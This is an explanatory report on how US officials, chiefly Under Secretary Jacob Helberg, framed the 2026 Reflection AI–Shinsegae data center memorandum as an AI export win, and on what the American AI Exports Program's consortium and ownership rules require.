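# How the US State Department Presented the Reflection AI–Shinsegae Data Center as an AI Export Success

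## The deal, the officials and the export program

On March 16, 2026, the American startup Reflection AI and the South Korean retail group Shinsegae signed a memorandum of understanding in San Francisco. They plan to build an artificial intelligence (AI) data center in South Korea that could draw up to 250 megawatts of electricity. It would be the country's largest AI data center, according to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm*. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the deal on X. The Trump administration hailed the deal as a win for its AI export program, according to an AFP report published by The Star as *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win*.

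That program, the American AI Exports Program, grew out of an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. It is meant to get other countries to run their AI on American technology and depend less on technology from US adversaries. South Korea is a US ally and home to two of the largest makers of memory chips, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Its government wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers, alongside the United States and China. A large data center there with American chips and models is the kind of project the order's drafters had in mind, but that does not mean the program had anything to do with this one.

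### The two companies

Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024, develops AI models. Two of its co-founders, chief executive Misha Laskin and chief technology officer Ioannis Antonoglou, attended the signing, according to the Korean technology outlet Digital Today. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion from Nvidia and other investors at a valuation of $8 billion. Reflection intends to buy the processors for the Korean site from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, which would make Nvidia both an investor in the startup and a supplier to its project.

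Shinsegae is one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. No Kyung-min (2026), in *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant*, wrote that the group has rarely strayed from traditional retail, but that its chairman, Chung Yong-jin, spent 2026 striking deals in AI, Hollywood entertainment and luxury hotels. The group wants to use AI at its E-mart stores to manage inventory, speed up delivery and analyze what customers buy. It also wants to enter the cloud business, renting out computing power to Korean businesses and government agencies. Under the memorandum, Shinsegae handles land, power, permits and financing, while Reflection provides the chips, models and engineering.

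### Jacob Helberg

Helberg holds the State Department's senior economic post and reports to the secretary of state. The post was called Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment when the Senate considered his nomination, and officials now shorten the title to Economic Affairs. He has held the post since October 16, 2025, according to Surf Wiki's *Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment*.

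Before taking the post, Helberg worked in the technology industry and campaigned in Washington for a harder line on China. According to the Milken Institute's biography, *Jacob Helberg*, he was Google's global lead for search policy and a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. From 2022 to 2024 he sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, where he argued for tariffs and for industrial independence from China. He founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology executives together with members of Congress, and in 2021 he published *The Wires of War*, in which he called for a stronger American strategy against China's technological ambitions. He also advised the White House Council of Economic Advisers before he joined the State Department.

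At his confirmation hearing, Helberg told senators that his experience had prepared him "to deploy American industry as a diplomatic instrument" (*Statement of Jacob S. Helberg*, 2025). He named strategic competition with China as the top policy priority and promised to build a secure technology supply chain "anchored around flagship projects". This testimony, given nine months before the Korean deal, helps explain why a diplomat would applaud a contract between a startup and a retailer.

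Since then, Helberg has worked mainly through Pax Silica, the State Department's partnership with allied countries on supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy. He led its launch in December 2025. Its members include countries that are not treaty allies; Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge* (2026) reported that Israel and Qatar had joined. Pax Silica is separate from the export program, which is under the Commerce Department.

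### Stack, weights, sovereignty, memorandum

Engineers use "AI stack" for the layers of technology that a working AI service needs. Executive Order 14320, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), defines five layers. From bottom to top, they are hardware (chips, servers, storage, networking and the cloud services that run on them), systems that collect and label data, AI models, measures that keep those models secure, and applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. A customer that buys all five from American companies depends on them at every level, which is much of the appeal for Washington. The term was unclear from the start. *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described a great deal of confusion about it inside and outside the government. Companies also use it loosely.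 A Shinsegae official spoke of "full-stack AI development for retail", a business plan for shops that has little to do with the order's five layers.

Reflection's models for the Korean site are to be open-weight, according to W.Media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory* (2026). "AI factory" is the industry's name for a data center used only for AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights. These numbers, often many billions of them, are set during training and determine what the model produces. Anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send in requests, so the developer can change the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. A developer cannot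 recall weights that a customer has already copied. Publishing the weights does not by itself reveal the training data, and the customer still needs the chips.

Sovereign AI means, roughly, AI that a country can run and control under its own law. According to AFP, countries usually want it so that they depend less on foreign platforms and can be sure that systems follow local rules, such as those on privacy. People disagree about how much control the term requires. Under a loose definition, the machines only need to be in the country. Under a stricter one, it would also matter who owns and operates the site, whose courts can order it to hand over data, and who can stop the supply of chips. Sellers tend to prefer the loose definition. In *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, an Nvidia company post, Martin applied the term to Korean systems with more than 250,000 Nvidia processors. Reflection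 and Shinsegae promise "fully sovereign frontier capabilities built and operated on home soil", where "frontier" means close to the most capable models anywhere. Reema Bhattacharya of the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft told AFP that most countries in Asia cannot realistically aim to supply all their own AI any time soon, and that they want to be less vulnerable.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what the parties intend. It usually sets out who would do what and the date by which they hope to sign a proper contract, and it may bind them on side matters such as confidentiality. It does not normally oblige anyone to build or pay until later agreements are made, such as a joint-venture agreement, a land purchase, a power contract, a loan and an order for chips. *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes the San Francisco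 document as an outline of the companies' intention to form a joint venture, so the deal was still a plan when Helberg praised it.

### Who does what in Washington

The Commerce Department runs the export program. Under the 2025 order, it invites consortia of companies to propose packages of American AI for sale abroad. The commerce secretary decides which packages to designate, or formally admit, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a designated package gets priority in government-to-government talks, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

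Commerce both promotes AI exports and controls them through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules for exporting advanced chips and grants the licenses. In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which covers foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A project can need a license from Commerce whether or not it is in the promotion program.

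The State Department handles diplomacy but has no power to designate a package. The order makes the secretary of state responsible for a single government-wide strategy to promote American AI abroad, for partnerships with particular countries and for work on foreign regulations that hinder American sellers. The secretary also chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates federal loans and guarantees, equity investments, political-risk insurance and feasibility studies. *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which plans for Commerce to select the consortia and for State and the finance agencies then to help close deals. Celebrating an AI export deal is therefore within a State Department official's role, but it does not amount to a decision under the program.

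Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has a say in designations through the White House science office, which helps set policy. Since September 2026 he has also been responsible for drafting a legal definition of "super intelligence".

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new term marks no technical difference. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI takes on the existing statutory definition of AI, and that earlier laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The American AI Exports Program of March 2026 and the American SI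 Exports Program of November 2026 are therefore the same program.

### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14320, the basis of the American AI Exports Program.
- Autumn 2025: Commerce publishes a request for information on the program.
- October 2025: Reflection AI raises $2 billion.
- October 16, 2025: Helberg takes office.
- December 2025: The State Department launches Pax Silica.
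- March 16, 2026: Reflection AI and Shinsegae sign their memorandum, and Helberg praises the deal on X.
- April 17, 2026: The two companies announce a further project, on AI in Shinsegae's retail business, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*.
- August 2026: The State Department starts a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).
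- September 2026: Chung meets Helberg and Laskin in Washington.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to say "SI" instead of "AI".
- November 2026: Commerce agrees to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, under what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) calls an SI Partnership.
- November 16, 2026: Commerce designates the first 33 consortia, each offering all five layers of the stack.
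- November 19, 2026: The new chip rule on remote access takes effect.
- November 30, 2026: Commerce's opening date for applications from on-demand consortia, which form around a single foreign deal and need not offer every layer.
- End of December 2026: Reflection AI and Shinsegae's own deadline for setting up their joint venture.

### The claims and who made them

Public discussion of the deal runs together several claims that need different evidence, and Helberg made only some of them.

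The claim that the deal resulted from the export program comes largely from the press. AFP called the deal a win for the program in describing the administration's reaction, and The Korea Times reported it as the first partnership under the program. Neither of the sentences that AFP quoted from Helberg's post mentions the program. Lutnick's attendance encouraged the connection. He came to the ceremony from the opening, at the same venue, of what The Korea Times called the National AI Data Center. This is apparently the place that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for AI exports. Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI* reports that he also pledged support for the project. But his presence at the signing is poor evidence that the program caused the deal, and Commerce designated its first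 packages eight months later. The claim needs some sign of what economists call additionality, meaning that the companies would not have made this deal, or not on this scale, without the program.

Helberg himself wrote that the countries which "will define the future of AI governance" are those building the infrastructure now. AI governance means the rules for how people develop and use AI, and the institutions that enforce them. His prediction is general and doesn't specify which country gains from a site like this one. South Korea would host the data center, while American companies would supply the chips and the models. If building infrastructure confers influence, either country could gain it, depending on who can set and enforce rules for the machines in practice.

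Helberg also wrote, "America's job is to make sure our allies are building it with us." This states a goal, but others have read it as a stronger claim that such deals actually keep allies with the United States instead of China. AFP mentioned the race with China as background, and Bhattacharya told the agency that Washington sees such deals as a way to "reduce reliance on China". That reading fits Helberg's general views, given what he told the Senate, and the policy set out in the 2025 order. Testing the claim would require knowing how likely South Korean companies and agencies were to choose Chinese AI without the deal, and whether an American data center would stop them from also using Chinese models.

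## What US officials said about the deal

A public statement is good evidence of what an administration wants and whom it hopes to impress. It offers little evidence that the government caused a deal, since officials can praise a private contract they did nothing to bring about. It also doesn't show that the project will be completed. The remarks on the Korean data center call for extra caution because most people read them in news stories that had already interpreted them.

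### Helberg's post on X

AFP quoted two sentences from Helberg's post. He wrote that the countries now building AI infrastructure "will define the future of AI governance", and then, "America's job is to make sure our allies are building it with us." The first is a forecast and the second a goal, and neither mentions China, chips or money. "With us" could describe a data center that an American company owns or one that it only supplies, and the amount of control Americans have would be very different in each case.

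The word "win" is AFP's. It appears without quotation marks in The Star's headline for the report and, in much the same form, in AFP's summary of the administration's reaction. Helberg is the only US official AFP quoted. "Win" may fairly describe his tone, but in the quoted lines he did not credit the program with any achievement.

The link to the US export program came at least partly from the Korean buyer, Shinsegae, which presented the deal as the program's first major example, according to BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure*. The retailer had an obvious motive, since it was entering an unfamiliar and expensive business and an American government label would probably help with lenders and local officials. Korean newspapers repeated the description. According to Digital Today's summary, the Wall Street Journal placed the deal within the Trump administration's technology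 export strategy. By September the claim had changed again. 김 (2026), in *정용진, 美 ‘AI 공급망 동맹’ 무대에…신세계 협력 확대*, a ZDNet Korea article, recalled that the data center had been introduced as the first project of an export program run by the State Department. Commerce runs the program, but the mistake is understandable because Helberg had by then become the American official most visibly attached to the deal.

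Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, described the project differently to different audiences. In the companies' announcement, he promised infrastructure that South Korea could "control, audit and evolve on its own terms". In remarks that Digital Today took from the Journal, he called open models "a Trojan horse that brings in infrastructure", meaning chips, software and applications, and added that Reflection was working to keep other countries from becoming dependent on Chinese infrastructure. Helberg's post is closer to the remarks in the Journal. Its phrase "with us" could sound like an offer of partnership to Korean readers and a promise of market share to American ones.

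### The ceremony in San Francisco

The companies signed at the venue where the Commerce Department had just opened its national center for AI exports. The International Trade Administration's *National AI Center* describes an office where the department's export specialists would connect American AI companies with "trusted foreign buyers". Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, later said that the center had opened in March with a focus on "rolling out the American AI Exports Program" and had since expanded its mission to include bringing commercial AI into federal agencies (Bordoloi, 2026).

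Just before the opening, Lutnick met venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, along with companies such as IBM, Intel and Salesforce, according to BCIU, the business council that hosted the meeting. He stands between Chung and Laskin in the photograph of the signing that Shinsegae gave to The Korea Times. Laskin told guests that the United States had made its first telephone call across the Pacific more than a century earlier from the building that houses Reflection's new San Francisco office. He said he hoped the deal would become a similar symbol.

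Lutnick's pledge of support has the most practical weight of any American praise for the deal, because he heads the department that licenses chip exports and runs the program. Still, Digital Today's account of the pledge mentions no loan, license or date. The two events were also convenient for both sides, since Commerce had a current example of an AI export for its opening day and Shinsegae had a US cabinet member in its photograph. This convenience quite possibly explains the timing better than any official role in the negotiations.

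The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), released the same day, is a call for proposals. Companies could apply for 90 days from April 1. The release quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, on the need to export American AI to allies, but it does not mention Reflection, Shinsegae or South Korea. It would have been the natural place to record the deal as the program's first result, so the omission also suggests that the department did not see the deal that way.

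Kratsios, the science adviser, also posted that the export program "is rolling out". That wording is consistent with a program that is just starting, but it does not show that the program produced the Korean deal.

Kratsios had explained the thinking behind the program a month earlier, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which Helberg attended as part of his delegation. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", and he urged countries to seek strategic autonomy and fast adoption instead of full self-sufficiency. By this definition, a country can run American chips and models and still call its AI sovereign, as the Korean project does. Kratsios also announced a National Champions Initiative, under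 which the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the American packages. Shinsegae has the kind of local role planned under the initiative, but it is a retailer and would be an odd choice as South Korea's AI champion.

When applications opened on April 1, Lutnick said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that the program's purpose was to get American AI systems "deployed at scale around the world". He also spoke of deepening ties with allies. The Korean site would serve both aims if the companies build it, which explains why he would want to be at the signing.

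### The technology agreement of October 2025

The administration was promoting American AI to South Korea before the companies signed. During Trump's state visit in October 2025, the two governments concluded a Technology Prosperity Deal, an agreement to cooperate in science and technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* lists "U.S. AI exports, AI standards, AI adoption" first among the agreement's areas of emphasis, followed by research security, 6G mobile networks, biotechnology supply chains and quantum technology.

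This supports part of what Helberg wrote five months later, since the two governments had already agreed to work on getting South Korea to build with American technology. But a commitment to cooperate on AI exports doesn't oblige a Korean retailer to buy from a particular startup, and the fact sheet doesn't mention any such project.

The White House fact sheet does name Amazon, which was to invest $5 billion in South Korean cloud infrastructure through 2031, and lists the investment among the president's achievements, alongside aircraft orders and gas contracts. Amazon Web Services was already a large investor in cloud infrastructure around the Pacific, and the fact sheet contains no evidence of what the company would have spent without the visit. The administration was therefore already in the habit of presenting private investments as results of its diplomacy, which is a reason for some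 caution about its praise for Reflection and Shinsegae.

### Pax Silica

Helberg's own program explains his post better than Commerce's does. South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, and a separate 2026 text on wider access to AI and its infrastructure, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35. Nine of the declaration's new signatories joined at a summit in Washington on June 25, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported.

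The *Pax Silica Declaration* treats the whole AI supply chain as a strategic concern shared by the governments. It lists "strategic stacks" on which they want to work together, from software and the most capable AI models through computing power and semiconductors to minerals refining and energy. The reasoning is that a shortage at any point can stop everything that depends on it. Chips cannot be made without refined minerals, and a data center cannot run without chips and electricity. Helberg described the danger more sharply in January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said opponents were using dependency "as a leash", according to the transcript published with Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He estimated that the members together held about 76 percent of the world's capacity for making semiconductors.

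The signers also say they "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including data centers. A Korean data center with American chips fits that goal well, and so does Helberg's phrase about allies "building it with us". The post makes more sense as a Pax Silica message than as an announcement about the export program. A photograph in Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) shows Helberg in Houston on March 17, the day after the San Francisco signing, for the ceremony at which Sweden joined the coalition.

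The declaration, however, is worded softly, with verbs such as "recognize," "encourage," "seek" and "intend." Its signers promise no money, set no deadlines and accept no duty to buy American. They do not name China, though the passages on dumping and "excessive dependencies" almost certainly refer to it. South Korea's signature shows that its government shares the general aim, but not whether it influenced Shinsegae's choice of partner.

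Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that South Korea pursues alignment with the United States to build industrial and geopolitical leverage, rather than as a goal in itself. On this account, Seoul would see the data center as a step toward needing America less, whereas Helberg treats having an ally build with America as the goal. American trade policy also gives allies some reason to keep their options open. When Helberg defended Pax Silica before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026, Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* identified the hearing's central tension as courting allies for partnerships while imposing tariffs on them.

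#### Projects and budgets

Helberg has described membership, policy and projects as the three lines of work under Pax Silica. The 2026 projects vary, and most involve small sums.

In February the State Department started a pilot "concierge" service to help Pax Silica signatories buy American AI products, according to Edwards's *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (2026). This is the Pax Silica project closest in purpose to the Shinsegae deal, and it began less than a month before the signing. If the department did help bring the companies together, it may have done so through this service, but Helberg did not credit the service with the deal in any remarks the press quoted. He also told the House committee about a competition for up to $200 million in foreign assistance to pay for secure, low-cost devices that run American software, according to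 Citizen Portal's *State Department Witness Says New "Paxilica" Coalition Will Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a machine-written summary of his testimony.

In the spring, Helberg announced an agreement with the Philippines to develop 4,000 acres and explore an industrial park there. The Pax Silica AI Assistance Project followed in August, with up to $50 million for a digital system that would certify the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment to speed them through customs. The first trial is with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Helberg told Bloomberg that he chose Panama after a visit in May and because of the country's interest, PYMNTS reported. According to the official notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, the U.S. Department of State expects to make one to three awards, with work starting on September 30 and lasting about two years, if funds are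 available.

None of these projects is a data center in South Korea, and their budgets would not go far toward one, since a large AI data center costs billions of dollars. Officials are open about this. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, an event with Helberg, the State Department official Jeremy Lewin said that foreign assistance would always be "tiny, tiny" beside the private capital that American companies can bring. Helberg contrasted two approaches: a government can invest directly in industry, as he said the previous administration had done with the CHIPS Act, or it can use policy to set private companies in motion. He favors the second. (The notice for the $50 million project lists its money as CHIPS funding.)

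If companies do the building, Helberg has to point to their deals as results. His claims are therefore hard to test, because when a government's role is to create favorable conditions, officials can present almost any American sale to an ally as a success of the policy, including sales that would have happened anyway.

### The Foundry School launch

Helberg spoke about the deal again on September 3, 2026, at the launch of the Foundry School in Washington. The school is a Pax Silica training program that the State Department and Stanford University designed for entrepreneurs, engineers and leaders in advanced manufacturing. According to Jamison (2026), in *Foundry School to Address Skilled Worker Gap in US Manufacturing*, its organizers are responding to an estimated need for 3.8 million skilled workers by 2033. The department is working with Congress to bring in participants from Pax Silica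 countries.

Chung Yong-jin, Shinsegae's chairman, attended the event at the invitation of Vice President JD Vance and the State Department. Other guests included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and senior executives from Meta, Micron and Applied Materials. Lee (2026) reported in *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington* that Helberg called the partnership between Shinsegae and Reflection an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries in advanced industries, and described Chung as a strong partner in building trusted AI supply chains. Laskin, who also spoke, presented the partnership as an example of how the United States and its allies cooperate in practice. Chung called the success of a US-centered supply chain alliance a task of the age, according to 김.

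The event shows that the administration was still interested in the deal six months after the signing. Officials were still using it as an example, and they gave its Korean sponsor access to the vice president. They had also moved further toward the language of Pax Silica. In the reported remarks, Helberg spoke of supply chains and allied industry, and the Korean press, not Helberg, brought up the export program.

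When Helberg used the word "milestone," Shinsegae and Reflection were still working to set up their joint venture and choose a site, as Lee also reported, so the deal was at most a diplomatic milestone.

### A settled doctrine or a single remark?

Unlike his first sentence, Helberg's second, on getting allies to build with the United States, states established policy that he has long repeated. At the Hudson Institute in January, he said that winning the AI race meant winning on innovation, market share and supply chains, and that American-led systems must become "the global default". He compared AI with an app store, where people want the one with the most apps, and concluded, "We want everyone on the American stack." Two weeks after the Korean signing, he wrote on X that Pax Silica was "knitting together the trusted network" that the AI race requires.

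He has been less consistent about how far the policy is aimed at China. In his June 2025 Senate statement, he put competition with China first. At Hudson, he said of his supply-chain work that "it's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". In December 2025, he defended the administration's decision to let some Nvidia AI chips go to China, arguing that the United States needs its technology to spread as well as to lead, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. He therefore treats selling American technology abroad as a goal in its own right. His post alone does not establish that Washington hopes the Shinsegae deal will reduce reliance on China, though analysts who say so may be right.

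The first sentence, which links infrastructure to governance, is much closer to a one-off remark. In his Senate statement, Helberg argued that countries which harness AI were pulling ahead economically, but he did not mention who would write the rules. The nearest parallel is his House testimony three weeks before the post, when he said that the nation controlling "the industrial foundation of artificial intelligence" would lead the century. Both statements treat infrastructure as a source of power. But leading the century means having wealth and strength, and a country can have both without any say over privacy or safety rules in Seoul.

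One could connect the two claims by arguing that if no international body sets the rules, the countries whose technology everyone uses will set them by default. Helberg came close to this argument in June 2026 at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, when he said that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) summarized the administration's position as a wish to shape global norms by keeping its technological lead. That summary is the reporter's, and Helberg's own remarks were more tentative. He said that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not yet decided.

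His dealings with Europe don't fit well with the idea that builders make the rules. At Hudson he called regulation the European Union's "biggest export" and complained that the EU had made it nearly impossible to build its own technology giants. In Brussels in April he attacked the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, under which American companies have paid heavy fines. So by his own account, a bloc that had built little was writing rules that the builders had to obey. He might reply that this cannot last, since he also told his Brussels audience that Europe's lag would take a generation to undo. But in practice he tries to influence rules by negotiating them, as diplomats usually do. He was in Brussels to argue with European officials about their laws, and Pax Silica includes talks on what counts as sensitive technology and on a "pro-innovation agenda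 on AI".

Helberg used the word "governance" favorably in connection with a data center, which was unusual for this administration. In New Delhi, a month before the post, Kratsios had used the word mainly when rejecting the attempt to govern AI globally through "bureaucracies and centralized control".

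## What the export program's rules require

When Reflection AI and Shinsegae signed their data center agreement, the Commerce Department was not yet accepting applications to the American AI Exports Program. The deal therefore cannot formally be the program's first partnership, although The Korea Times reported it as such. The program's documents are still useful for judging the deal, because they set out what a group of companies must offer before the US government will promote its package abroad. They show roughly how close the Korean plan came to qualifying and how it might still qualify.

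### From the order to the first applications

Executive Order 14320 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for selecting and promoting full-stack packages of American AI, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The department announced the program's launch on October 21, 2025, the ninetieth day.

Commerce launched the program as a consultation. A week later, it published a request for information on what the AI stack should contain, how consortia should form, which foreign markets to target, what federal support to offer and how to judge proposals (Federal Register, 2025). It first set a deadline of November 28, then extended it to December 13 in a second notice (Department of Commerce, 2025). Officials were therefore still collecting advice on what an application should look like three months before the San Francisco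 signing. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and at times confused.

On the day of the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced its call for proposals and described two kinds of group that could apply. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that can supply every layer of the stack to buyers around the world. An on-demand consortium forms around a single deal, and the department called such groups "custom-made" options. An American startup bringing chips and models to one Korean retailer closely resembles an on-demand consortium, which may be how the deal got its label. But neither kind of group could apply until April 1, sixteen days after the signing.

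On-demand groups had to wait much longer. The Department of Commerce's detailed notice of April 10 covered only pre-set consortia and left the rest to later guidance. After the first round closed on June 30, the department's *AI Consortia* page still listed the on-demand route as "coming soon". The route opened on November 30.

The published rules create no pilot group and no provisional or honorary membership that could have given the deal an earlier or informal status. Both kinds of consortium go through the same selection process, which ends with a decision by the commerce secretary. However, Commerce can help companies without using the program. In its April notice, it reserved the right to support "other U.S. companies seeking specific opportunities outside of the Program", and the Department of Commerce (2026) said when it opened applications that the program complements older tools,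 including the US and Foreign Commercial Service and the department's Advocacy Center. Lutnick's pledge of support at the ceremony could easily have meant that kind of help. If so, the deal received ordinary export promotion, which Commerce also offers to companies that have never applied to the program.

### What a consortium has to show

The Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the criteria. Commerce wrote them for pre-set consortia, so they are an imperfect guide to what it will require of a single deal, but they are the fullest account of what it means by an American package.

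An applicant must cover all five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must be a member of the consortium. Applicants measure that share by the ex-factory price of goods and the contract value of services. One company can cover several layers or belong to several consortia, and a consortium needs no particular legal form. Commerce promises to read the definitions of the layers "expansively", so that companies can propose products that customers could deploy.

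One member, the anchor, leads the group, submits the proposal and deals with the department. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States. A subsidiary of a foreign parent does not qualify, even if it is incorporated in the United States. The anchor must also affirm that it has experience selling abroad and can manage delivery in several countries.

#### Ownership and Chinese suppliers

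The rules also bar any member, subcontractor or local partner that is headquartered or incorporated in a "country of concern", or that has a majority owner from one. The term, which Commerce takes from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, includes China. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology as nearly total and notes that it extends to Hong Kong and Macau.

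The notice leaves a gap on hardware. It requires applicants to disclose any hardware-layer products from a company in a country of concern, but does not ban such products outright. This is probably because a large data center contains many parts, and some of them are likely to be Chinese.

The rules are stricter for AI models. A country of concern must not own or control the owner of a model's intellectual property, and the notice omits the word "majority" here, although it uses it for other suppliers. US persons or companies must also own and control at least 51 percent of that owner.

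A special rule lets a consortium use an open-weight model from a company that is not majority American, provided that an American company that passes both ownership tests deploys, integrates, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. An American firm could, for example, build its package around a French open-weight model. The reasoning seems to be that once anyone can download the weights, who runs the model for the customer matters more than who trained it. But Commerce will not designate a package containing an open-weight model developed by a company from a country of concern, such as China, whoever operates it.

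#### Foreign "National Champion Enterprises"

Foreign companies can join a consortium as ordinary members. In exceptional cases, one can be the largest hardware supplier or the model supplier, and Commerce calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. The consortium has to request the exception and explain why it would serve the US national interest, and it can use the exception only in the foreign company's home country. A Korean champion could therefore be the largest hardware supplier in a package for South Korea but not in one for Japan. Even in the South Korean package, it would not formally be the anchor of the hardware layer.

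The name is easy to confuse with a similar title for American exporters. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* on a plan to give that title to more than two dozen companies that the administration wants to help sell abroad. The enterprises in the notice are foreign partners, and the two labels have no legal connection.

#### The decision

In its application, the group must also name at least one target country or region and explain who will build, own and operate the system. It must list the federal help it wants and flag any products or customers that might raise export-control problems. The group does not need a buyer to apply, but it may attach letters of intent.

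The Department of Commerce aims to check within 14 business days that an application is complete, and to decide within 60 days after that. Officials judge whether a proposal is in the national interest, considering compliance with the rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages, so applicants do not compete for places. According to Commerce's *FAQs*, a group can be refused if, for example, it cannot affirm that it meets the ownership rules, or if someone connected with a member is under criminal investigation over export controls. A group that is refused can revise its proposal and apply again.

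#### What designation brings

A designated package goes on the menu that American officials show to foreign buyers, and its sponsors may get a place at official events. Designation can also bring priority in diplomacy, licensing and federal financing, but Commerce promises only one or more of these benefits, and only when officials judge that giving them is in the US interest. Licensing officers and lenders still apply their own tests, and the notice states that designation does not guarantee a license, loan, advocacy or sale.

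The value of these benefits would depend on the project. The Biden administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, put South Korea in the top tier for access (S&P Global, 2025). Priority in licensing would probably be less useful to a Korean site than to one in a country that Washington trusts less. Federal financing might be more useful, because Shinsegae is responsible for finding the money.

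### The 51 percent test for hardware

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer is American. That share is harder to check for AI servers than for most manufactured goods, because American companies design the leading processors but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The memory chips beside the processors often come from South Korea, whose semiconductor companies S&P Global describes as major suppliers to Nvidia.

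The notice defines US content as the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States. This includes the costs of American inputs, American assembly and "U.S. services associated with the manufacturing". Commerce borrowed the definition from the rules for its paid export-promotion services.

The table shows the arithmetic for an imaginary AI server with an ex-factory price of $400,000. All the figures are invented.

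| Part of the price (invented figures) | Value | Where the value arises |
|---|---|---|
| Making and packaging the processors | $60,000 | Taiwan |
| Memory chips | $60,000 | South Korea |
| Processor design and software | $80,000 | United States |
| Chip company's profit margin | $100,000 | United States |
| Circuit boards, power supplies and cooling parts | $40,000 | United States |
| Final assembly and testing | $30,000 | United States |
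| Other parts | $30,000 | Other countries |

The strictest count includes only American parts and assembly, which come to $70,000, or 17.5 percent of the price, far too little for the server to qualify. If Commerce accepts chip design and software as services associated with manufacturing, the American share rises to $150,000, or 37.5 percent, which is still too low. The server qualifies only if the chip company's profit also counts, which would bring the American share to $250,000, or 62.5 percent.

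The answer depends less on where the chips come from than on how Commerce treats design and profit, which the definition doesn't mention. Its references to "manufacturing" and "costs" favor a narrow reading, under which a server full of American-designed chips could count as mostly foreign. That would be a strange result for a program meant to export American AI, so officials have a reason to prefer a broader reading.

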